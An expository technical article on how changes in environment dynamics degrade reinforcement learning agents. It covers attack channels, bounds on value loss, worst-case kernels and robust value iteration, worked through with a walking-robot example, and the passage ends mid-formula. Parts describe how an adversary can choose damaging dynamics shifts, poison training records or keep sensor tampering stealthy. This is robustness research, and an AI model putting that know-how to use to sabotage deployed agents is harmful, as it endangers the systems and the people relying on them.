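# How changes in environment dynamics degrade reinforcement learning, and how such changes can be hidden

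## Environments, policies and where an attacker can interfere

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and the agent receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, the agent learns to favour actions that bring high scores. Researchers have applied the method to games, energy systems, trading, robots and the fine-tuning of language models.

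An agent learns from how its environment responds to its actions, and those responses can change. A robot that learned to walk on dry concrete may meet a wet floor, or its battery may run down and weaken its motors. Someone may also change the environment on purpose, either to make a trained agent fail or to teach a new one the wrong behaviour. The effects are harder to trace than an error in a single prediction, because each of the agent's actions affects the situation it faces next.

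### States, actions and the transition kernel

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines with five parts. A state s describes the situation at one moment, and an action a is something the agent can do in that state. The transition kernel P, also called the dynamics, gives the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s,a,s′) is the score for that step. The fifth part is a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

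A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. Policies can also use the whole history, but in an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any other.

The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinking the later ones:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

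With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value, and a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 100. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. A run from s consists of one step and then a run from wherever that step leads, so the value obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) ( r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) )

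Grand-Clément writes the expected return as R(π, P), a function of both the policy π and the kernel P. Most of reinforcement learning holds P fixed and looks for the best π. The return can fall when P changes and the agent still follows a policy that suited the old kernel.

A walking robot with two states, upright and fallen, is enough to show this. While upright it can walk fast, for a reward of 1 per step, with a probability q = 0.001 on each step of a fall that ends all further reward. Or it can walk slowly, for a reward of 0.6 per step, and never fall. With γ = 0.99 the Bellman equation for fast walking reads V = 1 + 0.99(1 − q)V, which gives

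V(fast) = 1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − q)) ≈ 91.0

and for slow walking V = 0.6 + 0.99V, which gives V(slow) = 60. The best policy is to walk fast and accept a fall about once in a thousand steps. Fast walking without any falls would be worth 100, so even this small risk costs nine points. The case for walking fast rests on q, and q belongs to the kernel, where the agent has no say over it.

Real walking controllers set a target for every joint and do not choose between two gaits, but the incentives are similar. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) gave their humanoids a reward on each step for staying up, along with rewards for matching a commanded speed. They ended the run when any part except the feet touched the ground. They found a discount factor of 0.97 helpful for plain walking and 0.99 for harder tasks such as dancing.

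### Training and deployment

During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy based on the rewards it brings. During deployment, the policy is put to use, usually without learning any further. The two stages often take place in different environments. Robots in particular tend to learn in simulators because a simulated fall does no damage, one computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once and faster than real time, and experimenters can repeat a run exactly (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*). Seo and colleagues trained their walking policies in 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

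A simulator's kernel never exactly matches the real one. Simulator builders usually treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, simplify how surfaces stick and slip, and leave out the battery, although motor torque falls when its voltage drops. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the "reality gap", the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the "performance gap", the difference in a given policy's return between them. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap if the policy performs well despite the differences. But a policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulated physics, then fail on the real machine. Engineers therefore often use domain randomisation, which means training across many randomly varied versions of the environment. Seo and colleagues varied mass, friction and the delay before an action takes effect, and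 pushed the simulated robots every few seconds.

Four learning algorithms recur in the experiments on changed dynamics. All use neural networks, and several train a "critic", a network that estimates the return that follows a given action.

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, improves the policy on fresh batches of experience and clips its objective to discourage large jumps away from the previous policy.
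- SAC, from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, reuses old experience and rewards the policy for randomness as well as for return.
- TD3, from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trains two critics and trusts the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overrate actions.
- DQN (deep Q-network), which goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), estimates future reward from raw screen pixels, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

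### Four channels of interference

An attacker can interfere with the loop between agent and environment at several points. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of more than sixty test tasks, traces these points through a single time step. The environment is in state sₜ, but interference with observations may show the agent a false state s̃ₜ. The agent picks an action aₜ based on what it observes, and interference with actions may replace aₜ with another action ãₜ before it reaches the motors. The environment then moves to a new state according to its kernel. Interference with the dynamics makes this kernel differ from the nominal one, the unaltered kernel that the designer had in mind. Finally, the agent receives a reward, which interference with rewards may falsify.

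These channels require different kinds of access. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) gives examples. An attacker might falsify observations by infecting the software that processes camera images, or alter actions by tampering with the wireless signal between a control centre and a motor. Changing the dynamics may need no access to the agent's software, since a different road surface can change them for a driverless car and a shifted weight can change them for a robot.

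False rewards do harm only during training because, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a finished policy no longer uses the reward function. An attacker can still use the other three channels after training. Schott and colleagues also note that a false observation at one step affects the rest of the run only if it changes the agent's decision at that step, whereas a change in the dynamics puts the environment itself in a different state, and the rest of the run continues from that state.

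A dynamics shift is any difference between two kernels, whether caused by wear, weather, a poor simulator or an adversary. A dynamics attack is a shift that an adversary chooses in order to harm or steer the agent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to implement such attacks in experiments. In the first, a second agent watches the state and applies forces or other disturbances at every step. In the second, the attacker sets a few physical parameters, typically once per episode (a single run from start to finish). Gu and colleagues, for instance, lengthen a simulated robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. Attacks through a few parameters often look more plausible because the altered environment still obeys consistent physics, but they give the attacker less freedom.

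The channels are less distinct than the list suggests. Most cases can be settled by checking whether the probabilities of the next true state have changed, given the current true state and the action the agent chose. If they have, the agent faces new dynamics, whatever the attacker tampered with.

### Replaced actions amount to new dynamics

By this test an attack on actions is a dynamics attack. Suppose that, with probability α, an attacker discards the agent's action and substitutes an action b drawn from the attacker's own policy π̄(b|s). The agent chose a, but the next state now follows

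P̃(s′|s,a) = (1 − α)P(s′|s,a) + α Σ_b π̄(b|s)P(s′|s,b)

This new kernel is a weighted average of the kernels of the available actions, and the reward is averaged with the same weights. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, proved that a policy that does best against the worst attacker of this kind also does best against the worst kernel and reward in the corresponding set of mixtures. They had physical disturbances in mind. A sudden push resembles an occasional replaced action, and extra weight on a robot resembles an opponent who pushes against every movement.

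Every attack on actions is equivalent to some change in dynamics, but the converse is false, as the walking robot shows. Suppose the agent chooses to walk fast and an attacker turns half of its steps, chosen at random, into slow ones. The average reward falls to 0.8 and the probability of a fall to 0.0005, so the value drops from 91.0 to 0.8/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9995), about 76.2. If the attacker replaces every step, the value is 60. This attacker can't lower it further, because every kernel it can produce is a mixture of the two gaits, and neither gait falls more than once in a thousand steps. An attacker who can grease the floor can raise q to 1, which makes the robot fall on its first step and reduces the value of fast walking to 1.

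How much an action attacker can do thus depends on what the agent can do. A robot that controls every joint can take actions that would throw it to the ground, and an attacker who can substitute those actions is nearly as powerful as one who controls the floor.

### False observations change only the dynamics that the agent perceives

An attack on observations, by contrast, does not change the probability of each next state given the true state and the chosen action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, stress that the environment still moves from the true state, not from the state the agent observes. If the sensors report an upright robot as fallen, the robot will do whatever its policy prescribes for lying on the floor, but gravity will still act on a robot that is standing up.

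What changes is the policy that the agent in effect follows. If an attacker shows the false state s̄ with probability g(s̄|s) when the true state is s, then, as *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out, the agent behaves as though its policy were

π_g(a|s) = Σ_s̄ g(s̄|s)π(a|s̄)

in an environment with its kernel intact. In the notation R(π, P), the attacker has moved π and left P alone. The damage can still be total. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which an attacker who misreports the states reduces the normally optimal policy to zero reward, while a policy that acts at random, and so ignores what it sees, still earns something. They also proved a limit on the harm: the loss is small if the policy's action probabilities differ little between the true state and any state that the attacker may show in its place.

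The two kinds of attack also call for different defences. Tessler and colleagues showed that when actions are randomly replaced, there is always a best policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Zhang and colleagues found that when observations are falsified, a randomised policy sometimes beats every fixed one, and in some cases no policy that uses only the current observation is best from every starting state.

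The distinction is easier to miss during training, because the agent learns about the kernel only through its observations. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) describes an attacker who picks one random relabelling of the states and applies it to everything the learner sees. The learner then finds a good policy for a relabelled kernel that exists only in its data. The attacker doesn't need to control the environment or know the true kernel.

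In the robot example, suppose an attacker alters the training records so that fast walking seems to end in a fall on 1% of steps. The learner then values fast walking at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), about 50.3, and chooses the slow gait, which is worth 60. It loses 31 points of real value, because the floor was never slippery and walking fast would still have earned 91.0. If the attacker had really made the floor that slippery, the records would look the same, but walking fast would have earned 50.3 and slowing down would have been the right response.

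*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes the sequence of true states from the sequence of observations. An attacker who controls the sensors can let the true states go wrong while the observations keep their usual statistics, which is one of several meanings of a stealthy attack. An attacker who changes only the dynamics cannot hide the change this way, because the agent sees the true states, which contain evidence of it.

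That evidence might go unnoticed. At first, a robot that falls twice in a thousand steps looks much like one that falls once. So it matters which changes to the dynamics reduce an agent's return the most, and which of those an attacker can hide. Algorithms may also differ in their sensitivity, the return they lose for a given size of shift. If they do, developers may also need to decide whether to measure that loss routinely, alongside an agent's score in the unchanged environment.

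## How far a small change in dynamics can move performance

On a dry floor the walking robot falls on one fast step in a thousand, and the value of walking fast is 91.0. If the floor gets wet and the probability q of a fall rises from 0.001 to 0.011, the robot still stays upright on 98.9% of its fast steps, but V(fast) = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.989) falls to about 47.9. A change of one percentage point in one entry of the kernel therefore nearly halves the value.

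Whether this is a large loss from a small shift depends on how one measures the shift. Researchers use several measures, and the same shift can look small on one and large on another.

### Measuring the shift

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. With finitely many next states, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

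TV = ½ Σₛ′ |P′(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)|

The distance between two kernels is the largest such value over all states and actions. On the wet floor, the probability of falling rises by 0.01 and the probability of staying upright drops by 0.01, so the distance is 0.01. Total variation ignores where the probability goes, so moving 1% of it from upright to fallen counts the same as moving 1% between two nearly identical upright postures. The distance also reaches its maximum of 1 if a simulator without randomness puts the robot's foot a millimetre from where the real foot lands, because the two distributions then have no outcome in common.

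KL divergence is the average evidence per observation, in nats, that data come from one distribution and not another:

KL(P′‖P) = Σₛ′ P′(s′|s,a) ln( P′(s′|s,a) / P(s′|s,a) )

For the wet floor, the KL divergence is 0.0164 nats per fast step. Swapping the two floors in the formula gives 0.0077, so the order matters. KL divergence is sensitive to changes in the probability of rare events. Biasing a fair coin to 51% heads is also a total variation shift of 0.01, but its KL divergence is only 0.0002, about an eightieth of the wet floor's. If a transition is possible under the new kernel but impossible under the old one, the divergence is infinite. By Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance.

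KL divergence is useful for detecting a change in dynamics, but a detectable change can leave performance unharmed. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static scores badly on KL divergence, yet every policy earns the same return in it as in the original environment.

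Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the misplaced foot it is one millimetre, which seems a fairer description than "completely different". But the user has to choose how to measure distance between states, and states that are close in posture may be far apart in value. A robot leaning just short of its tipping point is close to one leaning just past it, but only the first will keep walking. Bounds that use Wasserstein distance therefore need a smoothness assumption. The bound in *Bounding the Difference between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems* (2023) depends on the discount factor, how far the kernel may move, and Lipschitz constants, which limit how abruptly the reward and the true kernel change between neighbouring states.

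Many experiments report only the change in a physical parameter, such as friction, mass or torso length. Such a change is easy to set and picture, but different parameters share no common scale, so 10% less friction can't be compared in size with 10% more mass. Equal changes in one parameter can also have unequal effects on the kernel. A robot might lose half its grip with no rise in q, then start falling ten times as often with slightly less grip. Parameters can also describe only changes that the simulator includes, so a simulator without a battery has no setting for a battery running down.

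### From one step to a whole run

For a fixed policy, the link between a shift and its cost has an exact formula. Let P now stand for the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, r for the list of expected rewards per step, and V for the list of values. The Bellman equation becomes

V = r + γPV

and its solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. Let P′ and V′ be the matrix and values after the shift, and assume that the expected reward for each step stays the same. This holds for the robot, which collects its reward for a step even if the step ends in a fall. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

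V′ − V = γP′V′ − γPV = γP′(V′ − V) + γ(P′ − P)V

and moving the term with V′ − V to the left gives

V′ − V = γ(I − γP′)⁻¹(P′ − P)V

The formula holds for shifts of any size. The factor (P′ − P)V is the harm done in one step, measured as the change in the next state's expected value under the old value function V. The factor (I − γP′)⁻¹ equals I + γP′ + γ²P′² + …, which counts the discounted visits to each state under the new dynamics. The total loss is the harm per visit times the number of discounted visits, summed over states.

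On the wet floor, each fast step moves 0.01 of probability from a state with value 90.99 to a state with value 0, which lowers the expected value of the next state by 0.9099. The robot takes a discounted total of 47.87 upright steps there, so the total loss is 0.99 × 47.87 × 0.9099, or about 43.1. This matches the difference between 91.0 and 47.9.

The same identity also lets us estimate the loss from data. In *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) run a policy in the new environment. At each step, they compare the reward plus the discounted value of the next state with the amount expected in the old environment. The discounted sum of these differences is, on average, the change in return. The values can come from a simulator, so only the runs have to take place in the real environment.

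Often an engineer knows only the size of the shift. Suppose that the total variation distance is at most δ for every state and action, and that rewards lie between 0 and r_max. No value can exceed Vmax = r_max/(1 − γ), so moving δ of probability changes the expected value of the next state by at most δVmax. The discounted visits to all states add up to 1/(1 − γ). Together these give

|V′(s) − V(s)| ≤ γδVmax/(1 − γ) = γδr_max/(1 − γ)²

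*Learn to Change the World* (Lu, Hassibi and colleagues, 2025) proves the bound in this form. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter, which is 100 for the robot. It appears twice in the bound because the agent can lose a whole horizon of reward after one bad transition, and every step within the horizon is another chance for a bad transition. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound.

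### Why the bound is too pessimistic

For the wet floor, with δ = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 0.99 × 0.01 × 100/0.01 = 99. That is more than twice the real loss of 43.1, and more than the 91.0 that the robot could lose. Most of the excess comes from counting 100 upright steps on which the robot could fall. The true count is 47.9, because a robot that has fallen cannot fall again.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed this double counting. The usual proof lets another δ of probability go astray on every step, so that after 1/δ steps more than all of it has gone astray. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. For rewards between 0 and 1 this leads to

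|V′(s) − V(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

which is 49.7 for γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. No smaller bound can hold in general, because Lobel and Parr found a case that reaches it. Their case has two states and amounts to a robot that never used to fall and now falls with probability δ on each step.

Their formula also suggests that whether a shift is small depends on its size relative to 1 − γ, so the same shift can do more harm to agents that plan further ahead. Discounting by 0.99 has the same effect on value as a 1% chance of the run ending on each step. A δ of 0.01 can double that chance and so halve the value. With γ = 0.9, discounting is already equivalent to a 10% chance of ending on each step, and the same shift can remove only about 8% of the maximum value.

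### Shifts of the same size that do no harm

Even the tight bound describes only the worst case. Suppose the robot has two upright states, one with the left foot forward and one with the right, and walks equally well from both. Moving 0.01 of probability from one state to the other produces the same total variation distance as the wet floor, but it doesn't change performance, because the two states have equal value and (P′ − P)V is therefore zero. Performance would stay the same even if all of the probability moved.

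A shift is also harmless if the policy never encounters it. For example, a floor that is dangerous only when walking fast makes no difference to a robot that always walks slowly. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) therefore gives a version of the bound that averages the total variation distance over the states and actions the policy visits, instead of taking the maximum, so shifts elsewhere do not affect it. But the average applies only to that policy. As Dann and colleagues point out, a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which another policy may learn to visit repeatedly.

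A total variation distance of 0.01 can therefore produce any loss from zero to about half of the maximum value. The size of a shift sets an upper limit on the loss, and its direction determines how close the loss comes to that limit. The worst direction moves probability from the best next states to the worst.

### Where straight-line estimates fail

An obvious shortcut is to compute the derivative of the value and multiply it by the size of the change. For fast walking,

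dV/dq = −γ/(1 − γ(1 − q))²

which is about −8,200 at q = 0.001. If q rises by 0.0001, the derivative predicts a loss of 0.82, and the true loss is 0.81. If q rises by 0.01, it predicts 82, nearly twice the true loss of 43.1.

The first-order estimate is off because it replaces (I − γP′)⁻¹ in the exact identity with (I − γP)⁻¹, and so counts visits under the old dynamics. It counts 91.0 upright steps on the wet floor, when the robot makes only 47.9. Lu and colleagues use this approximation for small changes, when deciding how to spend a limited budget on improving an environment, and they suggest recomputing it as the environment moves away from its starting point.

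The derivative can also underestimate the loss in performance, which is more worrying. Suppose a wet patch appears beside the robot's path and a worn joint makes the robot drift slightly to one side. Either change alone is harmless, because the robot doesn't reach the patch without the drift, and the drift does no harm on dry ground. The derivative for the two changes together is zero because the robot never visits the patch under the original dynamics, but a robot with both problems will sometimes fall. An engineer who tests small changes one at a time would miss this interaction.

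### Three different losses

So far the robot has walked fast on both floors. If it can learn a new gait, "the loss from a dynamics shift" could mean three things. Let π be the best policy for the original kernel P, and π′ the best policy for the changed kernel P′. For the robot, π is fast walking and π′ is slow walking, since slow walking is worth 60 on either floor and fast walking is worth only 47.9 on the wet one.

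| Loss | Definition | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-policy loss: the old policy in the changed dynamics | R(π, P) − R(π, P′) | 91.0 − 47.9 = 43.1 |
| Best-policy loss: the best policy available in the changed dynamics | R(π, P) − R(π′, P′) | 91.0 − 60 = 31.0 |
| Transfer loss: a policy learned in the changed dynamics and used in the original ones | R(π, P) − R(π′, P) | 91.0 − 60 = 31.0 |

The fixed-policy loss applies when a robot trains on a dry floor, stops learning, and then works on a wet one. The best-policy loss remains even if the robot adapts perfectly. Slowing down recovers 12.1 of the 43.1 points lost, and no algorithm could recover the rest while the floor stays wet. The transfer loss applies when a robot trains on a wet floor, or in a simulator with too little friction, and then works on a dry floor. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand,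 Sawant and colleagues, 2026) applies sensitivity analysis to this setting.

The best-policy loss and the transfer loss are equal here only because the wet floor does not affect slow walking. Suppose it caused falls on 0.2% of steps during slow walking. Slow walking would then be worth 50.1 on the wet floor, still slightly better than fast walking. The best-policy loss would rise to 40.9, but the transfer loss would stay at 31.0, because slow walking would still be worth 60 on a dry floor.

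Best-policy loss and transfer loss can differ completely. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, with the reward behind the left door in the original environment and behind the right door in the changed one. The best-policy loss is zero because the reward is available in both environments, but the transfer loss and the fixed-policy loss are total. Dann and colleagues note more generally that two environments can have the same optimal value but no near-optimal policy in common, so an agent trained in a simulator with the right optimal value may still learn the wrong behaviour.

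The bound γδVmax/(1 − γ) covers the best-policy loss as well as the fixed-policy loss, as Lu and colleagues show. The old policy is still available after the change, so the best new policy can do no worse. The transfer loss needs twice the bound. Lobel and Parr split it as follows:

R(π, P) − R(π′, P) = [R(π, P) − R(π, P′)] + [R(π, P′) − R(π′, P′)] + [R(π′, P′) − R(π′, P)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π′ is the best policy for P′. Each of the other two compares one policy in two environments, so the bound applies to each. A learner in the wrong environment can both underrate the good policy and overrate the bad one. The robot only underrates the good policy, and its three brackets are 43.1, −12.1 and 0, which add up to 31.0.

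Xu and colleagues split the difference between two returns into a "dynamics-induced" and a "policy-induced" gap, but the size of each gap depends on which change is made first. If the floor becomes wet before the robot slows down, the change in dynamics lowers the return by 43.1 points and the slower gait recovers 12.1. If the robot slows down first, the change of gait accounts for the whole 31.0-point loss, and the wet floor doesn't lower the return any further.

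### When the agent chooses its own environment

Lu and colleagues derived their bound for an agent that can deliberately change its environment. Their example is a robot that has to cross a fast river and can lay stepping stones first. At the upper level, the agent picks a transition kernel for each episode by deciding where the stones go, and at the lower level, it learns to move under that kernel. The stones may not end up where the robot wanted them, an error of at most δ_c in total variation, and the robot may misjudge the resulting river, an error of at most δ_g.

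The two errors add up, so within one episode the value can be wrong by as much as γ(δ_c + δ_g)Vmax/(1 − γ). The upper level covers many episodes and has its own discount factor λ, which divides the bound by 1 − λ and so makes it ten times larger when λ = 0.9. The bound now includes the horizon three times, twice within the episode and once across episodes. Further terms account for the agent's mistakes about which kernel its stones are likely to produce.

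The 2025 paper multiplies the error within an episode by the probability of the most likely starting state, which is 1/n when n states are equally likely. That factor makes the bound far too small. If the wet-floor robot could start in any of a thousand equivalent upright postures, the factor would shrink the bound from 99 to about 0.1, although the robot loses 43.1 from each one. Lu, Hassibi and colleagues (2026) drop the factor from this part of the bound in *Adversarial Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems*, their slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They keep it in one of the terms for mistakes about the upper level, where the same objection applies.

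### First-order sensitivity of the best achievable value

Bounds cover the worst shift of a given size. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, estimate how much one particular small shift would reduce the performance of an agent that adapts to it, over a fixed number of steps. They replace the kernel P with (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q describes an unusual event and ε is its small probability, and take the derivative of the optimal value with respect to ε.

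The derivative of the optimal value is the largest of the derivatives of value for the policies that are optimal under P, each computed with the policy held fixed. If only one policy is optimal, the derivative of the optimal value is that policy's derivative, and the agent's ability to adapt makes no difference to first order. A tiny change in the dynamics can make the old policy only very slightly worse than the new best one.

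The robot's discounted problem behaves in the same way. Fast walking remains the best policy until q reaches about 0.0067, so up to that point the best-policy loss equals the fixed-policy loss. At the threshold, both gaits have a value of 60, and the derivative depends on the direction of the change. If q falls, the best policy's value rises by about 3,600 points per unit. If q rises, an adaptable robot can slow down, so the best-policy loss stays at 31.0 however slippery the floor becomes. This ceiling cannot be predicted from the derivative at q = 0.001.

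In *Sensitivity of multiperiod optimization problems with respect to the adapted Wasserstein distance*, Bartl and Wiesel (2022) prove similar first-order approximations without fixing Q in advance. They limit how far the model may move in adapted Wasserstein distance, a form of Wasserstein distance for processes that unfold over time.

Planners in freight logistics often leave rare events out of their models for lack of data, and Kern and colleagues wanted to help them find out which omissions matter. Their example is a shop that can stock up to four items and sells them over three periods. Demand in each period is one, two or three items, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Starting with empty shelves, the best ordering policy earns 16.5 on average. The derivative of average earnings with respect to an event's probability is −34.1 for a period with no demand and +16.0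 for a period with demand for four items. A 1% chance of no demand in each period would lower average earnings by about 0.34, while a 1% chance of demand for four items would raise them by about 0.16, so the planner has more reason to collect data on periods without demand.

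## Which changes do the most damage to a learned policy

Kern and colleagues could calculate how much one particular rare event would cost a shopkeeper. An attacker, or an engineer preparing for the worst, wants to find which kernel lowers the return the most, out of all those within some distance of the nominal one. They can calculate this if they know the nominal kernel, but otherwise they have to search for the answer, usually with a simulator.

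### The worst change in a single state

Suppose the robot's next step can leave it balanced (value 90), off balance (value 70), or on the ground (value 0), and an adversary may move 0.01 of probability between these outcomes. The expected value of the next state falls by 0.2 if the probability moves from balanced to off balance, by 0.7 if it moves from off balance to the ground, and by 0.9 if it moves from balanced to the ground. Under a total variation budget, the worst change therefore takes probability from the highest-valued next states and gives it to the lowest-valued one. If the best next state has less probability than the budget allows, the adversary takes all of it and then takes from the second best.

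A limit on KL divergence leads to a different worst case. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, derive it as

P_worst(s′|s,a) ∝ P(s′|s,a) e^(−ηV(s′))

so each nominal probability shrinks or grows depending on the value of the outcome. The number η sets how strongly the adversary favours bad outcomes, and the adversary raises it until the budget runs out. An outcome with a nominal probability of zero keeps that probability for every η. A total variation budget has no such restriction, and lets the adversary send the robot to a state that it could never normally reach in one step.

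The harm in a state counts again each time the agent returns there. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give a formula for the total loss when the adversary has a separate budget in every state. For a total variation budget δ(s,a), it amounts to

loss = γ Σ d(s,a) δ(s,a) (V_best − V_worst)

Here d(s,a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s under the nominal kernel, and V_best and V_worst are the highest and lowest state values after the attack. The formula holds as long as the probability of moving to the best state is always at least as large as the amount the attack removes from it. For the walking robot with δ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.99 × 90.99 × 0.01 × 47.87, or 43.1, which is the loss on the wet floor. This calculation multiplies the visits before the change by the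 values after it, whereas the earlier one multiplied the visits after the change by the values before it, but both give the same result.

Under this formula, an attacker with a limited total budget does the most damage by changing the dynamics in states the policy visits often and where one bad outcome greatly reduces the return.

### Robust value iteration

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set U, the collection of kernels that an adversary, or nature, may choose from. The worst-case return of a policy π is the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U, and a robust policy makes this minimum as large as possible. Kim and Sreenath trace the standard solution to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. It adds one step, the second below, to the usual way of computing values:

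1. Give every state a provisional value, such as zero.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in the uncertainty set that gives the lowest expected value of the next state.
3. Multiply that expected value by γ and add the reward.
4. Take the result for the best action as the state's new value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

The values that come out satisfy a robust version of the Bellman equation:

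V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ min_{p∈U(s,a)} Σₛ′ p(s′)V(s′) ]

Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge to a single solution. The same method finds the worst case for a trained policy if step 4 uses an average over actions, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, instead of the best action.

Suppose the adversary has a total variation budget of 0.01 for each of the robot's gaits. The upright state's value is 1 after one pass and 1.98 after two, and it comes within 1% of its final value, 47.9, after about 220 passes. The robust policy is to walk fast. Slow walking would have a value of only 30.2 because the adversary can make the robot fall on 1% of its slow steps, even though the robot never falls when it walks slowly on the nominal floor.

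A KL budget of 0.0164 nats, used in place of this one, is exactly enough to turn the dry floor into the wet one. Fast walking is again worth 47.9, but slow walking is worth 60, because a KL budget does not allow falls that have zero probability under the nominal kernel. The robust policy is now to walk slowly. The two budgets allow the same damage to fast walking but lead to opposite choices of gait. The right choice depends on whether slow walking cannot fail or just hasn't failed yet, and no algorithm can determine that from the nominal kernel.

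Kim and Sreenath also show that the worst-case loss under a small KL budget ε is at most of order √ε. Cutting the budget to a quarter therefore only halves this bound.

### Why rectangular sets are convenient and pessimistic

Step 2 treats each state and action separately, which is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices for any other. In a looser version, s-rectangularity, the choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another, but the choices for different states remain independent.

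Rectangularity splits the search over entire kernels into small searches, one for each state and action. Without it, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every such problem.

The drawback of a rectangular set is that the adversary can choose the worst dynamics in every state at once. Suppose a robot alternates between climbing a stair and pulling a sledge, earns 1 per step, and never falls on an ordinary floor, so that its value is 100. On a slippery floor it falls on 2% of its climbing steps, and on a sticky floor it falls on 2% of its pulling steps. No floor is both slippery and sticky, so the robot's value on the worst single floor is about 49.9. But a rectangular set that contains both floors also contains a kernel in which the floor is slippery during every climb and sticky during every pull, and under that kernel the value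 is 33.6.

The excess grows with the number of states. Kumar and colleagues compare a spherical set of kernels, in which large changes in some places leave less room for changes in others, with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, a cube. A circle fills 79% of its square, but a ten-dimensional sphere fills only 0.25% of its cube. The rest of the cube lies towards the corners, where large changes happen in many places at once. A robust policy built for the cube guards against these combined changes, even though the sphere excludes them.

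The same 2025 paper describes a partial way around this difficulty. The proof of NP-hardness relies on uncertainty sets with many separate linear constraints, and it does not apply when there is a single limit, or budget, on the total size of the change. Kumar and colleagues showed that such a set is a union of rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget among states and actions. In effect, the adversary splits the budget first and then attacks each state separately. Kumar and colleagues used this structure to compute worst cases much more efficiently than by brute force.

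### The same direction of change in every state

A kernel for a thousand states has a million entries for each action, so the worst change could be very complicated. For a common family of uncertainty sets it turns out to be simple. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied rectangular sets that limit the size of the change by an ℓₚ norm, a standard way of measuring the length of a list of numbers. They proved that the worst kernel for a given policy has the form

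P_worst = P − bkᵀ

The list b specifies how much probability the adversary moves in each state. The list k specifies which next states lose probability and which gain it, and is the same in every state. The change bkᵀ is a rank-one matrix because every row is a multiple of k.

The norm determines k. With p = 1, which is total variation up to a factor of two, probability moves from the next state with the highest value to the one with the lowest. With p = 2, next states above the average value lose probability and those below it gain probability, in proportion to their distance from the average. With p = ∞, every next state above the median value loses the same amount of probability, and every one below it gains that amount.

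For the robot, b is 0.01 in the upright state, and k is +1 for upright and −1 for fallen. The 2025 paper turns this structure into a formula for the loss that uses only quantities from the nominal environment:

loss = γ(k·V)(d·b) / (1 + γ k·V_b)

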